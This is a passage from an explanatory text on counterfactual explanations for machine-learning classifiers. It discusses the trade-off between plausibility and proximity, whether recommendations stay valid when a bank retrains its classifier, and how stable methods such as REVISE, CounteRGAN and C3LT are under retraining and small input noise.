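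Dandl and colleagues found the same trade-off on artificial data with a known density. They compared several methods, including their own, which models the data with random forests. More plausible counterfactuals tended to be further from the original input and to change more features. Their model's density tracked the true density better (median correlation 0.84) than distance to the nearest real record did (0.69).

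Their method returns a set of counterfactuals at different points on this trade-off. In one example, a classifier rated a batch of Taiwanese coffee beans as bad. One counterfactual moved production to Colombia, changed the variety of bean and more than doubled the altitude of the farm. Another only raised the altitude, from 800 to 953 metres. The first shows a coherent profile of good coffee, but the second would be much more useful to a farmer in Taiwan, if suitable land is available.

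### Whether the advice survives a new classifier

A longer route may be worthwhile if it leads to advice that lasts. Banks replace their classifiers, and several classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can treat the same applicant differently. There is a good reason to expect more agreement where data are dense. If two classifiers that decide between approval and refusal have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, they can disagree on at most a share $e_1+e_2$ of the population. The region where they disagree and the density is above $\gamma$ therefore has a volume of at most

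$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{\gamma}.$$

No such limit applies in sparse regions, where there are too few people for a disagreement to affect accuracy.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by generating counterfactuals for one classifier and checking them against others of similar accuracy. They used up to 20 linear classifiers and 10 random forests. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals kept the desired decision more often than those of the competing methods in every case except on HELOC, when counterfactuals generated for a random forest were checked against linear classifiers.

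A method could outperform the others and still give unreliable advice. On HELOC, fewer than one in six counterfactuals from any method kept their decision when the team switched from a linear classifier to random forests. These classifiers were about 70% to 80% accurate, so under the bound above, two of them could disagree on half the population.

Moving well past the decision boundary, as PROBE does, can also keep a counterfactual valid under a new classifier, even when the recommended record is unrealistic. In tests by Garg and colleagues on Adult, a random forest that the search had not used assigned the desired class to all of PROBE's outliers and none of C-CHVAE's inliers.

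Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025), in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, ran a small stability test on handwritten digits. They compared REVISE with CounteRGAN, which trains a network to produce the change to an image directly, and C3LT, which trains a network to move latent codes from one class to another. One task was to turn 1s into 8s, and the other to turn five different digits into 8s. They then retrained the classifier ten times from different random starting weights.

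| Task | Method | Valid at first | Valid after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s into 8s | REVISE | 100% | 80.5% |
| 1s into 8s | CounteRGAN | 15% | 13.5% |
| 1s into 8s | C3LT | 65% | 64.5% |
| Five digits into 8s | REVISE | 100% | 95.4% |
| Five digits into 8s | CounteRGAN | 47% | 37.0% |
| Five digits into 8s | C3LT | 100% | 100% |

REVISE's counterfactuals were less stable on the task with only two classes, which surprised the researchers because that task has a simpler boundary. The gap between the classes may explain this. The original classifier separated 1s from 8s with 99.95% accuracy, so there are probably very few images between them to determine where the boundary runs. Each retrained classifier can place the boundary somewhere else in the gap, and REVISE tends to stop just past the original one. A density threshold should help here, but the study didn't test a method with one.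 All the methods it tested used a generative model, so it can't show whether the VAE made REVISE more or less stable.

### Different advice for nearly identical inputs

Sahatova and colleagues also added noise to the original digits, at levels too low to change their appearance much. REVISE still produced a valid counterfactual every time, but its counterfactuals for the original and noisy versions of a digit could look noticeably different, perhaps because the search followed another path through the latent space. C3LT's counterfactuals differed less. If a bank's explanations were this unstable, two almost identical applicants would receive different advice.

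A density constraint can make these differences larger. Suppose a classifier rejects anyone whose single feature is between −0.5 and 0.5, and approved applicants cluster around −2 and 2. Without a density constraint, applicants at −0.01 and 0.01 get counterfactuals at about −0.5 and 0.5. If a density threshold excludes everything between −1.3 and 1.3, the counterfactuals move to −1.3 and 1.3. Both are now more realistic, but they are 2.6 apart instead of 1. Giving each applicant both options, as Dandl and colleagues' method could, would remove most of the unfairness.
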